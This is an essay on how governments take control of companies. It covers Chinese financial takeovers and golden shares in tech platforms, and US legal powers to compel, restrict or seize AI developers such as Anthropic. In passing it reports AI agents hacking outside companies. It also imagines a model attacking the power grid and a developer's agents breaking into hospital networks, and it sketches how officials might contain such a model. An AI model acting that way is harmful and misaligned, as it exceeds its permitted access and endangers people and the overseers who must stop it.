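Chinese regulators have taken over private financial groups much as Germany took over Rosneft's subsidiaries, but the Chinese takeovers ended within a few years, and the main owners usually lost everything. In technology, the state has mostly left owners and managers in place, but since 2018 state funds have bought stakes of about 1 percent in the subsidiaries behind several of the country's largest news and video apps.

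### Anbang and Baoshang Bank

Anbang Insurance Group grew from a car insurer into the owner of New York's Waldorf Astoria hotel in little more than a decade, largely by selling short-term investment policies. The authorities detained its chairman, Wu Xiaohui, in June 2017, and on February 23, 2018, the insurance regulator took over the company for a year.

The regulator relied on Article 144 of the Insurance Law, which allows a takeover if an insurer has far too little capital, or if it has broken the law in a way that may seriously endanger its solvency. A working group from the main financial agencies took on the powers of the shareholders' meeting and the board. The law limits a takeover to two years.

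In April 2018 an industry fund that insurers finance through a levy put 60.8 billion yuan into Anbang and ended up with about 98 percent of it. Two state companies held the rest, so the private shareholders had nothing left. Policyholders were still paid, and by January 2020 Anbang had paid out about 1.5 trillion yuan on its short-term policies without a default. A new company, Dajia, took over the sound insurance businesses, and the takeover ended that February, when its two-year term expired. Anbang itself went into liquidation.

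A Shanghai court sentenced Wu to 18 years in prison for fraud and embezzlement. He had married a granddaughter of Deng Xiaoping, and some observers thought he had lost a political struggle. That may explain the timing, but a company that needed 60.8 billion yuan of new capital was probably in financial trouble too.

Baoshang Bank, based in Inner Mongolia, belonged almost entirely to Tomorrow Holding, the financier Xiao Jianhua's group. The central bank later said that Tomorrow had used 209 shell companies to borrow about 156 billion yuan from Baoshang and had repaid none of it. On May 24, 2019, the central bank and the banking regulator took over Baoshang under the Commercial Banking Law, which allows takeovers when a credit crisis threatens depositors. They hired the state-owned China Construction Bank to run the bank's daily business.

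Baoshang's individual savers got all their money back, as did companies and banks owed up to 50 million yuan. Larger creditors had to negotiate and recovered about 90 percent on average. Lenders had assumed that the state would never let a bank's creditors lose money, and they abruptly became wary of other small banks.

In 2020 a new state-backed bank, Mengshang, took over Baoshang's business in Inner Mongolia, and Huishang Bank took the branches elsewhere. Baoshang canceled 6.5 billion yuan of bonds that ranked below its other debts. A Beijing court declared what was left of the bank bankrupt in February 2021, and its shareholders got nothing.

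### Tomorrow Holding and HNA

Xiao had disappeared from a Hong Kong hotel in January 2017. On July 17, 2020, regulators took over nine more companies linked to Tomorrow, including four insurers, two trust companies and two securities firms. Tomorrow publicly objected that the firms were sound, but regulators extended the takeovers to the two-year limit. Most of the businesses then went to new owners, many of them state-backed, and one trust company went bankrupt. In August 2022 a Shanghai court sentenced Xiao to 13 years in prison and fined Tomorrow 55 billion yuan.

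HNA, an airline group from the island of Hainan, had borrowed heavily to buy stakes in companies such as Hilton and Deutsche Bank. It was not an insurer or a bank, so the takeover provisions did not apply to the group as a whole. In February 2020 the Hainan government sent in a working group, officially at HNA's request, and the working group's leader became HNA's executive chairman. On paper HNA had agreed to this control, but it owed so much to state banks that it could hardly have refused.

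The working group spent almost a year going through HNA's debts. Creditors then applied to a Hainan court, which reorganized HNA and 320 related companies together. The old shareholders lost their interests, and a private steel group, Liaoning Fangda, took control of the airline in December 2021.

### From a party decision to 1 percent stakes

The special management share began as a way to reduce state ownership. In November 2013 the Communist Party's Central Committee called for experiments with such shares at important state media companies that were becoming commercial businesses. The state could give up its majority stake in a publisher, for example, and still control what the company published.

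Regulators then applied the idea to companies the state had never owned. In 2016 the media regulator advised state groups taking special management shares to demand at least 1 percent of the company, a board seat and the right to review content, according to the NZ Herald. Rules on internet news issued in 2017 provided for such shares at qualifying online news services. Egypt Independent, citing company filings and public registers, reports that state entities took 1 percent stakes in Weibo, 36kr, Qutoutiao and Kuaishou between 2018 and 2022. All four companies distribute news or videos.

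Some of the buyers belong to the China Internet Investment Fund, which China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), set up with the Ministry of Finance in 2017. By 2022 the fund had invested in more than 40 technology companies. Most of these stakes did not appear to carry special rights, so a state fund's name on a shareholder list is not enough to identify a special management share.

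The evidence for the best-known stakes is uneven. Corporate records show that the state has a 1 percent holding and a board seat at a ByteDance subsidiary. A source quoted by NDTV said the subsidiary holds some of the licenses for the apps Douyin and Toutiao. Business records show that an entity under the CAC's fund bought 1 percent of an Alibaba subsidiary, Guangzhou Lujiao, in January 2023. The subsidiary appointed a director named Zhou Mo. A mid-level CAC official has the same name, but the records do not establish that they are the same person.

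Reports conflict on whether state entities had taken a stake in Tencent by January 2023. The NZ Herald described the terms as still under discussion that month, but a Stanford Law School news summary refers to records from the same month showing state entities taking golden shares in both Alibaba and Tencent.

### What the share confers

Weibo, a social media company listed in New York and Hong Kong, gives the clearest official account of these rights. Its parent is a Cayman Islands company. Chinese law restricts foreign ownership of internet services, so the parent doesn't own Beijing Weimeng, the Chinese company that holds its main operating licenses. Four employees hold 99 percent of Weimeng and have signed contracts giving Weibo their votes and the right to buy their shares.

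In April 2020 a company called WangTouTongDa, which belongs to the state internet fund, paid 10.7 million yuan for the other 1 percent. Weibo's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists what it received besides its share of the profits:

- the right to appoint one of Weimeng's three directors;
- a veto over certain matters related to content decisions;
- a veto over certain future financings of Weimeng.

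The state investor has not signed the contracts that the employees signed, so Weibo cannot vote the investor's 1 percent stake or force the investor to sell it. Two directors can outvote the state's director on ordinary business, but they cannot override its vetoes. Sayari (2026), a seller of corporate ownership data, writes that golden shares can give the government control over content and major investment decisions. The filing supports this claim for some decisions at Weimeng but does not describe a general power over Weibo.

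The price valued Weimeng at about 1.07 billion yuan, or roughly $150 million, which was low for a company so important to Weibo. Weibo's licensed Chinese companies brought in about $1.5 billion of revenue in 2025, but they pass most of their economic benefits to Weibo through service fees, so a 1 percent share of what remains may not be worth much. The ByteDance stake cost only 2 million yuan in April 2021, according to KrASIA's *Chinese government builds stake in unit of TikTok-owner ByteDance*. The state was probably paying for the rights rather than for a financial return.

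The state's rights at ByteDance appear to concern editorial matters even more directly. A student brief at GW Law reports that the state's director may chair a "content safety committee" and that the shareholder can veto the appointment or dismissal of Douyin's editor-in-chief. The government chose Wu Shugang, who had supervised online commentary at the CAC, as director. These details are more specific than anything in Weibo's filing, but no ByteDance filing is available to confirm them. These stakes work much like the American government's golden share in U.S. Steel.

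### Why buy a share at all

The Chinese government can give a company orders without holding a share in it. The CAC can fine a platform or remove its apps. Rules on algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI already bind Chinese developers whoever owns them, as Mint's *China is moving fast on AI. It’s also keeping it in line* describes. The government can also work through party committees inside companies. Research by Lin and Milhaupt, summarized by Stanford Law School, found that the proportion of companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen whose charters formalized the committees' role had risen from 6 percent in 2018 to about 37 percent. These figures do not cover ByteDance, which is unlisted, or Weibo, but companies without such a charter clause can have party committees too.

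The state may want a special management share because it provides information. A regulator usually learns about a decision when a company applies for a permit or announces it, while a director learns about it when the board discusses it. The law professor Angela Zhang gives the example of the ride-hailing company Didi in *China's Golden Tech Grab* (2022). The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) advised Didi to undergo a cybersecurity review before listing in New York. Didi went ahead in June 2021 and raised $4.4 billion, and the CAC announced an investigation within days. Didi eventually had to delist. A state director might have learned about the plan earlier and vetoed it.

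But the CAC evidently knew enough about the listing to object beforehand, so Didi illustrates the lack of a veto better than a lack of information. No public record shows what the state directors at Weibo or ByteDance have reported back. It seems very likely that they report something, but the value of those reports can only be inferred.

The formal veto has the best documentary support, because Weibo discloses it. Unlike a fine, a veto lets officials stop a financing or an appointment privately, before it happens, and without publishing an order that someone might challenge. There is no publicly confirmed case of the state using one, but that is only weak evidence against its importance, because managers who expect a veto won't put the proposal to the board. Zhang's stronger objection is that boards do not normally decide how an app collects data or treats its drivers, so the veto misses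 much of what regulators care about.

Another theory is that a state shareholder signals protection. In 2022 some investors hoped that these stakes would replace the regulatory crackdown that had cut the value of Chinese technology companies by more than $1.5 trillion, but Zhang doubted it. Weibo had a state-appointed director from 2020, yet the CAC fined it 44 times between January and November 2021. In December the CAC fined it again and publicly reprimanded its executives, and its shares fell by almost 10 percent.

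She also cites Full Truck Alliance, a truck-hailing company in which the state fund had invested. The CAC opened a surprise review of the company two weeks after its New York listing. This case is weaker evidence, because the fund's stake may have been an ordinary investment.

The fines show that the share does not make a company immune, but they do not rule out milder treatment. The first 44 came to just over $2 million, or about $46,000 each, which is trivial for a company with annual revenue of more than $1.7 billion. Weibo also stayed on the New York exchange. A proper test of the theory would compare Weibo with a similar platform that had no state shareholder, but most of its close rivals have had one too.

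Media scholar Angela Xiao Wu explains the shares as something companies gave the state in exchange for a license. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Golden shares in Chinese platforms* (2025), she finds that many private platforms gave the state certain decision-making powers to obtain news data, a key business asset. She adds that the shares ended up limiting the companies' ability to profit from global markets.

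Wu's account best fits the pattern of investments, which are concentrated in news and video companies and are usually made in the subsidiary that holds the licenses, not in the parent. It also explains why the companies agreed, though they may not have agreed freely, since a news app cannot operate without a license that only the state can grant. The license theory is compatible with the veto theory, because one concerns what the company gets and the other what the state gets.

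### Manus and DeepSeek

The Chinese government took no shares in its most prominent intervention in an AI company, Manus. Manus makes AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as market research and coding on their own. Its parent company, Butterfly Effect, started in China but closed its offices there in July 2025 and moved to Singapore. Meta, the owner of Facebook, bought Manus that December for more than $2 billion.

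China's commerce ministry announced an investigation in January 2026. In April the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's main economic planning agency, prohibited foreign investment in Manus and told the parties to withdraw from the deal. The commission's office for foreign investment security reviews issued the order, according to Business Standard's *China orders Meta to unwind $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. Meta said the purchase had fully complied with the law.

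The order was more effective than it first appeared. It was not obvious how China could enforce it against a company in Singapore, and someone briefed on the commission's thinking called it mainly a warning about similar deals and a source of leverage before a summit with President Trump, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. By June, however, Meta had cut its operational and data ties with Manus, as Lee (2026) reports in *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*. On August 11 Manus announced that it would become independent again and warned that some users might lose data, according to ChinaTechNews' *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026).

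The order and the separation are documented, but it is unclear why Meta complied. Five unnamed sources told reporters that Chinese officials summoned Manus's two founders to Beijing in March and then barred them from leaving the country. If this is true, China controlled the people Meta most needed, much as it controlled the staff of Nexperia's Chinese unit. Meta also earns billions of dollars a year from Chinese advertisers, which would have given it a reason to comply even if the founders had been free to travel.

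IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal* repeats a report that American investors now need government approval to invest in Moonshot AI, StepFun and ByteDance. Chinese authorities have not publicly confirmed such a rule, which would add to a longer decline in foreign investment. According to Wang, in *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, foreign investors took part in 54.8 percent of Chinese venture capital deals by value in 2018 but about 20 percent in 2023, and state funds have become more important since.

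One of them has invested in DeepSeek, the Hangzhou company known for powerful, inexpensive models. In June 2026 DeepSeek raised about $7.4 billion in its first outside funding round. Most investors had to put their money into a partnership managed by the founder, Liang Wenfeng. The National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, which had at one point planned to lead the round, put about $150 million directly into the company, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* reports that the fund was the only outside investor to keep voting rights.

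At a valuation of just over $50 billion, the fund would own about 0.3 percent of DeepSeek. It could not outvote Liang on its own, since he owned nearly 90 percent before the round. The stake would count as a special management share only if it came with a board seat or a veto, and nobody has reported either. On the Sinica Podcast's *The Platform State*, Zhang and her colleague Alex Yang interpret the stake as a way to keep DeepSeek aligned with Chinese chipmakers. That is plausible, but DeepSeek was helping Huawei and others adapt their chips to its models before the fund invested.

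Almost all of this comes from unnamed sources. The main exceptions are stock exchange filings from July 2026, in which two companies disclosed small indirect stakes in DeepSeek. One filing implied a valuation of about 351 billion yuan, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b*, but neither filing concerned the state fund's rights. In October DeepSeek raised roughly $15 billion more, partly from state-backed institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* and The Standard's *DeepSeek wrapping up $15 billion fundraising to fuel AI race*. DeepSeek has reportedly hired a bank to prepare a Shanghai listing, and the prospectus would have to disclose its main shareholders and any special voting arrangements.

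## Which emergency powers reach an AI developer

China used its foreign investment rules to stop Meta's purchase of Manus. Congress has never passed an emergency power designed for AI models, so American officials have also had to use laws written for other purposes. Since 2023 they have demanded test results, threatened to compel a sale, told military contractors to drop a supplier and restricted exports. They have not taken possession of an AI company or any part of one.

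### From safety reports to an ultimatum

In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act to make AI companies report on their most powerful models. They had to describe their training runs, their handling of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The reports were about to begin in January 2024, according to *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024).

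The order relied on Title VII, which lets the government collect information about industry. Officials could not use it to stop a company from releasing a model that had failed its tests. Rozenshtein recalls in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026) that Republicans called even this overreach. President Trump revoked the order on the day he returned to office in January 2025.

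Thirteen months later his Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use the act's compulsory powers against Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In the fall of 2025 the Defense Department, also called the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

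At a meeting on February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he said, the department would label it a supply-chain risk and stop working with it. Alternatively, the department might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to comply. This account is undisputed, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026).

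The government's main concern was control of military operations. Its lawyer told an appeals court that Anthropic was in effect demanding "an operational veto", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with the company, said its leaders had told him the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to either ban. That would probably take too long for an officer facing incoming missiles.

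Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not anticipate how much AI could reveal about Americans. It said it had never objected to a particular military operation, and it offered to help the department switch to another supplier. That offer weakens the veto argument, since Hegseth had said many other suppliers were available. However, replacing Claude would still take months.

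Anthropic refused the terms on February 26. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation. The government never issued an order under the Defense Production Act, so no court has decided whether it could have.

### Two designations and two rulings

Under a supply-chain designation, the state refuses to buy from a company, and that refusal also binds other contractors. The designation does not give the state the company's output, premises, business, votes or shares. Hegseth used two statutes with similar procedures but different definitions of the risk.

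Section 3252 of Title 10 concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce unwanted functions into it or "otherwise subvert" it. Section 4713 of Title 41 covers "any person" who may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce unwanted functions into it or "otherwise manipulate" it.

On August 27 Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, struck down the designation under section 3252. She found that Anthropic did not meet the definition and that the department had denied it a fair hearing beforehand. She also held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism.

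Her evidence included the government's conduct. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael sent Anthropic draft contract language and wrote that they were "very close here". Anthropic also showed that it could not access, alter or shut down a model after delivering it to the department, and the government did not rebut this.

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the designation under section 4713. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had stopped the model from doing tasks for government users more than once. He held that such training could "manipulate" a product even if the company meant well. *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the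 court accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions".

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier that can withhold or change a critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the words around "manipulate" limited it to deliberate subversion or deception. The majority's reading could cover a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Henderson seems right, because every software company decides what its product will refuse to do, though Katsas had a fair point that section 4713 says "any person" instead of "adversary".

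Both courts can be right about the statutes, because the definitions differ, but they disagree about why the government acted. Lin thought Anthropic's public statements were a substantial motive, while Katsas thought the department had acted only because Anthropic refused a contract term.

Katsas's explanation is more convincing for the narrower step of removing Claude from military systems, since the department might well have done the same to any supplier that rejected the term. It does not explain why Hegseth announced that military contractors could do no business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. Section 3252 did not authorize that ban, and Lin struck it down too.

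The D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the department keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, but not out of the whole federal government. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed several panel rulings in favor of the executive since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

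### The argument for compelling a developer

Hegseth's other threat raises a different question, which is whether the government can force a company to supply a model on terms it has rejected. Using the arguments that Rozenshtein sets out, a government lawyer could reason as follows:

1. Title I of the Defense Production Act covers materials, services and facilities, and an AI model is at least one of these.
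2. The President can require a company to accept a contract, and he can allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary. Those conditions can include the terms of use.
3. If a model without its usual restrictions counts as a different product, the act also reaches products that a company could make but does not sell.
4. The First Amendment does not protect the company from such an order.

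The first premise, that the Defense Production Act covers AI, is the best supported. The government already places priority orders for software and computing services, and Biden's executive order on AI treated the technology as within the act's scope. But that order relied on a different title of the act from the one that authorizes priority orders, so it is not a precedent for compelling a sale.

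The second premise is harder to judge. The act's regulations normally let a supplier reject an order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regular terms of sale, and Anthropic's terms included its restrictions. But the Commerce Department can direct otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording on allocation arguably favors the government.

However, allocation ordinarily means dividing a limited supply. An official who allocates copper may need to attach conditions to make sure it goes into shells. A ban on using Claude for surveillance is unrelated to how much Claude is available, so the government would be using a rationing power to rewrite a contract. Courts have had few chances to consider this, because the government has barely used allocation since the Korean War.

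Anthropic would argue it sells Claude only with restrictions, so an unrestricted Claude is a new product. The government would argue the weights and capabilities are the same and only the contract differs. The government has the better argument if Anthropic can remove the restrictions by deleting a contract clause, but not if it must change the model itself.

On the third premise, FEMA and the Department of Homeland Security have said that the government can use the act to make companies accept contracts for products they do not ordinarily supply. James Baker, a law professor and former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, replies that if Congress meant that, it should have said so clearly. The regulations also let companies reject orders for items they do not supply, again unless Commerce directs otherwise.

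Rozenshtein adds that the major questions doctrine would count against the government, but only three justices relied on it in the tariff case. Congress also plainly meant the Defense Production Act to let Presidents compel some production, so the Act is a better basis for compelling companies than the tariff statute was for imposing taxes.

The free speech premise matters most if the government demands retraining. A developer could argue that training a model involves editorial choices, and that retraining would force it to express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognized that some of social media companies' choices about what to show users are protected expression, but several justices questioned how far that protection extends. Lin's ruling does not settle the question, because it concerned punishment for criticizing the government.

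The government could reply that it wants a tool for its own analysts and does not require the company to say anything to the public. That is a good answer if only a contract changes, but it is less convincing if employees must train a model to assist with something they think is wrong.

The closest precedent for compulsory retraining comes from 2015 and 2016, when the FBI asked courts to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. One judge in New York refused because Congress had chosen not to grant that authority. The FBI relied on a general statute about court orders, so its case was weaker than a President's would be under the Defense Production Act.

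A developer that disobeyed a valid order would risk prosecution. Charlie Bullock, a legal analyst cited by Rozenshtein, suggests that it would more likely comply under protest and immediately ask a court to suspend the order.

### Seizure laws still in force

The Defense Production Act no longer lets a President take property, but three older laws still allow some forms of seizure.

Section 18 of the Selective Service Act (50 U.S.C. 3816), which Justice Clark thought Truman should have used, lets the President order "articles or materials" that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces or the former Atomic Energy Commission. If the supplier refuses or fails to deliver, he can take possession of its plant, mine or "other facility".

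A copy of model weights on a disk might count as an article, and a data center is certainly a facility. But most customers use a model over a network without receiving a copy, which looks more like a service. Section 18 does not mention services, while Title I of the Defense Production Act does. A model that a developer made only for the military would fit section 18 better than one it also sold commercially.

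10 U.S.C. 2538, since renumbered, applies in war or when war is imminent. It lets the President order products that a company usually makes or is "capable of" making. Baker finds this wording missing from the Defense Production Act, and its use here suggests that Congress knows how to demand new products when it wants them. If the company refuses, the President can take over a plant that is equipped, or could readily be converted, to make arms or necessary supplies for the armed forces.

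The government could have argued that this law applied during the war with Iran, which began at the end of February 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*. A developer could have answered that "war" means one Congress has declared, and that a data center does not "manufacture" a model. Training a model does, however, turn electricity and data into something the military can use.

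Section 706 of the Communications Act (47 U.S.C. 606) is the only one of these laws written to let the government close facilities as well as use them. After proclaiming a state or threat of war, the President can shut down facilities for "wire communication" or let a federal department control them, with compensation to the owners. A separate provision covers radio stations in a wider range of emergencies.

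The act defines wire communication to include equipment and services incidental to a transmission, so the definition probably covers the cables and routers that connect a data center to its customers. It fits the processors poorly, because they mostly calculate rather than transmit data. The President could therefore try to cut a model off from the internet, but the law gives him no obvious power to stop the model from running in the data center.

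### Three imagined orders

Suppose the Navy orders a developer to answer its requests to an existing model before anyone else's, at the usual price and on the usual terms. The developer can process a million requests an hour. The Navy sends 200,000 and other customers send 900,000, so 100,000 of theirs must wait. This is an ordinary priority order. If the Defense Production Act has not expired, Congress has authorized the order and, in Jackson's terms, the President's power is at its maximum.

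Suppose the order requires the developer to retrain the model so that it no longer refuses to choose human targets. If Title I covers retraining, the President again acts with the authority of Congress. If it does not, the government could argue that Congress never considered the subject, which would put the order in Jackson's zone of twilight. Frankfurter's argument against Truman, that Congress had specifically considered seizure and rejected it, would be harder to make here.

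Even a statute that clearly authorized the order might not make it lawful. If compulsory retraining violates the First Amendment, no part of the federal government can require it.

Finally, suppose troops occupy a data center and the President cites no statute. If he wants the model for military planning, his position is very close to Truman's. Congress has provided for compulsory orders and for seizure when suppliers do not fill them, and it let the broader requisition power in the Defense Production Act lapse. A court would probably place the occupation in Jackson's third category and rule against the President.

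It is less clear what a court would do if officials believed that a model in the data center was minutes away from attacking the power grid. None of the surviving seizure laws plainly covers that danger. That gap helps the President under Clark's reasoning, which would let a President act in a grave emergency for which Congress had provided no procedure. Clark might accept a brief occupation that ended once the danger had passed, but Black would still require authority from a statute or the Constitution.

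### Pressure without an order

The government may not need to win these arguments if a company gives in to a threat. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that developers use to train AI models, resigned over a personal scandal on November 12, 2026. The board reinstated him on November 23 after Trump and Vice President Vance pressed for his return.

The Washington Post then reported that Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, had discussed using the Defense Production Act to pressure Nvidia's board. The act does not let the government appoint a chief executive. According to Tom's Hardware's *US defense officials considered using Cold War law to force Nvidia*, the idea was to make Nvidia shift more production to military projects, which could have reduced its profits.

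A Pentagon official said the conversations "never happened", according to Hindustan Times' *Pentagon denies Hegseth, other officials weighed using Cold War-era law*. The Post relied on unnamed sources, and the other outlets that carried the story were repeating its report. It is unclear whether the idea reached Trump. A person familiar with the board's thinking said the directors had not seen the talks as a threat, according to the Free Press Journal's *Pete Hegseth, Pentagon Officials Discussed Using Wartime Law To Pressure Nvidia Board*.

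According to the report, Hegseth and Feinberg argued that Huang's leadership was vital to national security. That argument might justify an interest in who runs Nvidia, but it would not justify ordering chips the military did not need. Bill Greenwalt of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told the Post that the act did not support tying up Nvidia in government contracts. He thought export controls would be more effective.

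Trump's direct appeal to the board is better documented than the discussion of the Defense Production Act. It may also have mattered more, because a company that depends on the government for export permits has reason to comply even if no one mentions the act.

### Obtaining a model and stopping one

Most of these laws were written for cases where the government wants more of something, so they are much less useful for stopping a dangerous model.

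An export directive is the closest the government has come to stopping a model. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5, a model that is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to a small group of defenders. It also released Fable 5, a version with added safeguards, to the public. On June 12 the Commerce Department told the company to keep both from "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic disabled both models for all customers.

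The directive did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans. Anthropic presumably did so because a company with millions of users cannot easily check everyone's nationality overnight. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored the models. Some analysts said the aim was to keep the Chinese government from gaining access to Mythos. Others complained that the process for lifting the controls had been opaque. The sudden loss of the models reportedly renewed efforts abroad to rely less on American technology.

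The case for the directive is strong if Mythos would have given a hostile government a new way to break into foreign networks. But the cutoff also took the model away from people using it to fix software. Export controls also would not stop a developer from running a dangerous model in its own data center with only American staff.

| Power | What it could obtain | What it could stop |
|---|---|---|
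| Defense Production Act, Title VII | Information about a model | Nothing directly |
| Defense Production Act, Title I | Priority access; perhaps different terms | Perhaps training, if officials allocate the computers to someone else |
| Section 18 and the former 10 U.S.C. 2538 | Military supplies, then the plant if the supplier refuses or fails | Civilian work at a seized plant |
| Communications Act, section 706 | Use of communications facilities | Network connections |
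| Supply-chain designation | Nothing | Military and contractor use |
| Export controls | Nothing | Foreign access, and in June 2026 everyone's |

Title I could stop a training run only indirectly. The President might allocate so much of a developer's computing capacity to military users that too little remained to train a new model. A distant precedent is the order that closed gold mines during the Second World War, issued by the agency that divided scarce materials among users. But officials closed the mines to free workers and equipment for other uses. A President who allocated computers merely to keep them from a developer would have trouble showing that someone else needed them.

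The European Union has a power written specifically for stopping AI models. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to require the provider of a general-purpose AI model to restrict its availability on the European market, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand access to a model to evaluate it, but it cannot take the model for public use or shut down a copy running in California.

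Britain has a very broad general emergency power, but none specific to AI. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make emergency regulations to requisition, confiscate or destroy property, with or without compensation. They can do this only when there is an urgent threat of serious damage that existing law may not be enough to deal with. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case.

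The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in Britain in November 2025, would let the government direct large data centers and other regulated companies when a threat to their networks endangers national security. The power might cover a model breaking into computer systems, but probably not one explaining how to make a pathogen.

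## What a government would need to run an AI developer

Even with a valid order, a President could end up with an AI developer that no longer works. When the government seized the coal mines in 1943, the coal and machinery stayed in place. An AI developer depends on files that an insider can copy, computers that often belong to another company, and specialists who can resign. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that ownership matters less than who holds the models, who can use them and who decides when to release them.

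### The parts a government would have to hold

Requisition is the obvious way to get model weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Officials could demand a copy and leave the company with its own, so the company would lose much less than a wholesaler whose warehouse of masks is requisitioned.

A government that only wants to use a model needs just one copy of it. To be the only one able to use it, the government would also have to find the backups, the copies in every data center that serves customers, and any copy that an employee or a thief had made. Seizing the whole company gives officials authority over the company's own copies but does not help them find a stolen one.

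The copy also loses value quickly. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* describes a scenario in which a model that the government obtains falls behind the best commercial models within three months. jhallard, who wrote it, worked for several years on the technical side of a leading developer.

Computing capacity is easier to take but may require a second order. A developer that rents its computers has a right to use them only while it pays, so seizing the developer does not give the government the data center. The government can use a priority order or an allocation to reach the cloud company directly. The Army likewise had to seize more of Montgomery Ward's business than the dispute covered.

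Staff would be the hardest part of an AI developer for a government to keep. Title I of the Defense Production Act exempts employment contracts. In 1946 a court could forbid the miners to strike against the government, but a court cannot make a researcher stay in her job, because the Thirteenth Amendment bans forced labor. California law lets her join a competitor, and jhallard notes that many of the most important researchers already have tens of millions of dollars.

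Much of what these people know isn't written down. The government can demand documents under Title VII, but jhallard describes experiments that succeed for reasons nobody at the company can explain. When the managers at S. A. Woods refused to cooperate, the Army hired another manufacturer to run the plant. By jhallard's count, only three or four companies can build the best models, so a company hired to run an AI developer would probably be a direct competitor and would learn its rival's secrets.

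Not everyone would leave, though. After OpenAI's agents hacked outside companies in July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading developers signed a letter urging the industry to slow down, according to Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026). Some of them might gladly work for an administrator who halted a dangerous training run. They would be more likely to resign if the government ordered them to remove a model's refusals, the demand that starts the departures in jhallard's scenario.

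A seizure or a share purchase leaves customers' contracts in place, but customers can still cancel. OpenAI has about 100 million paying users, or 8.5 percent of those who use ChatGPT each week, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. Many of them might not want to send their questions to a company run by the American government. If they left, the company would lose revenue and data that it uses to improve its next model.

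Trustees and majority shareholders formally control a company's foreign offices, but that did not help Nexperia's new managers in Dongguan. Losing a sales office would be tolerable, but losing a foreign data center that holds the model's weights would be more serious, because a local court could forbid the staff to delete them.

### A possession order served at noon

A hypothetical developer in California rents 200,000 chips from two cloud companies. It uses half of the chips to serve customers and half to train a new model. The company also has an office in London and leases space in a data center in Ireland. One morning its AI agents break into the networks of several hospitals. The company says it has stopped them, but officials doubt it. Suppose Congress has already passed a law that allows 60 days of federal possession in such cases and requires a vote of Congress for any extension.

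The President signs an executive order directing the Secretary of Commerce to take possession of the company. The Secretary appoints an administrator from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the department's office for testing models. The administrator hands the chief executive the order and a letter making him operating manager for the United States. He signs under protest, as the steel companies' presidents might have done in 1952. If he refuses, the administrator needs a deputy who has already agreed to take over, because the service will have trouble long before a court rules.

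She first orders that nobody delete or move any weights or activity logs. She wants to lock out everyone who could copy the weights, but some of them keep the service running, and no federal team could replace them that afternoon. So she leaves the engineers on duty with their access, records what they do and blocks large transfers out of the company. She lets the model keep answering questions but cuts off the agents' access to outside computers.

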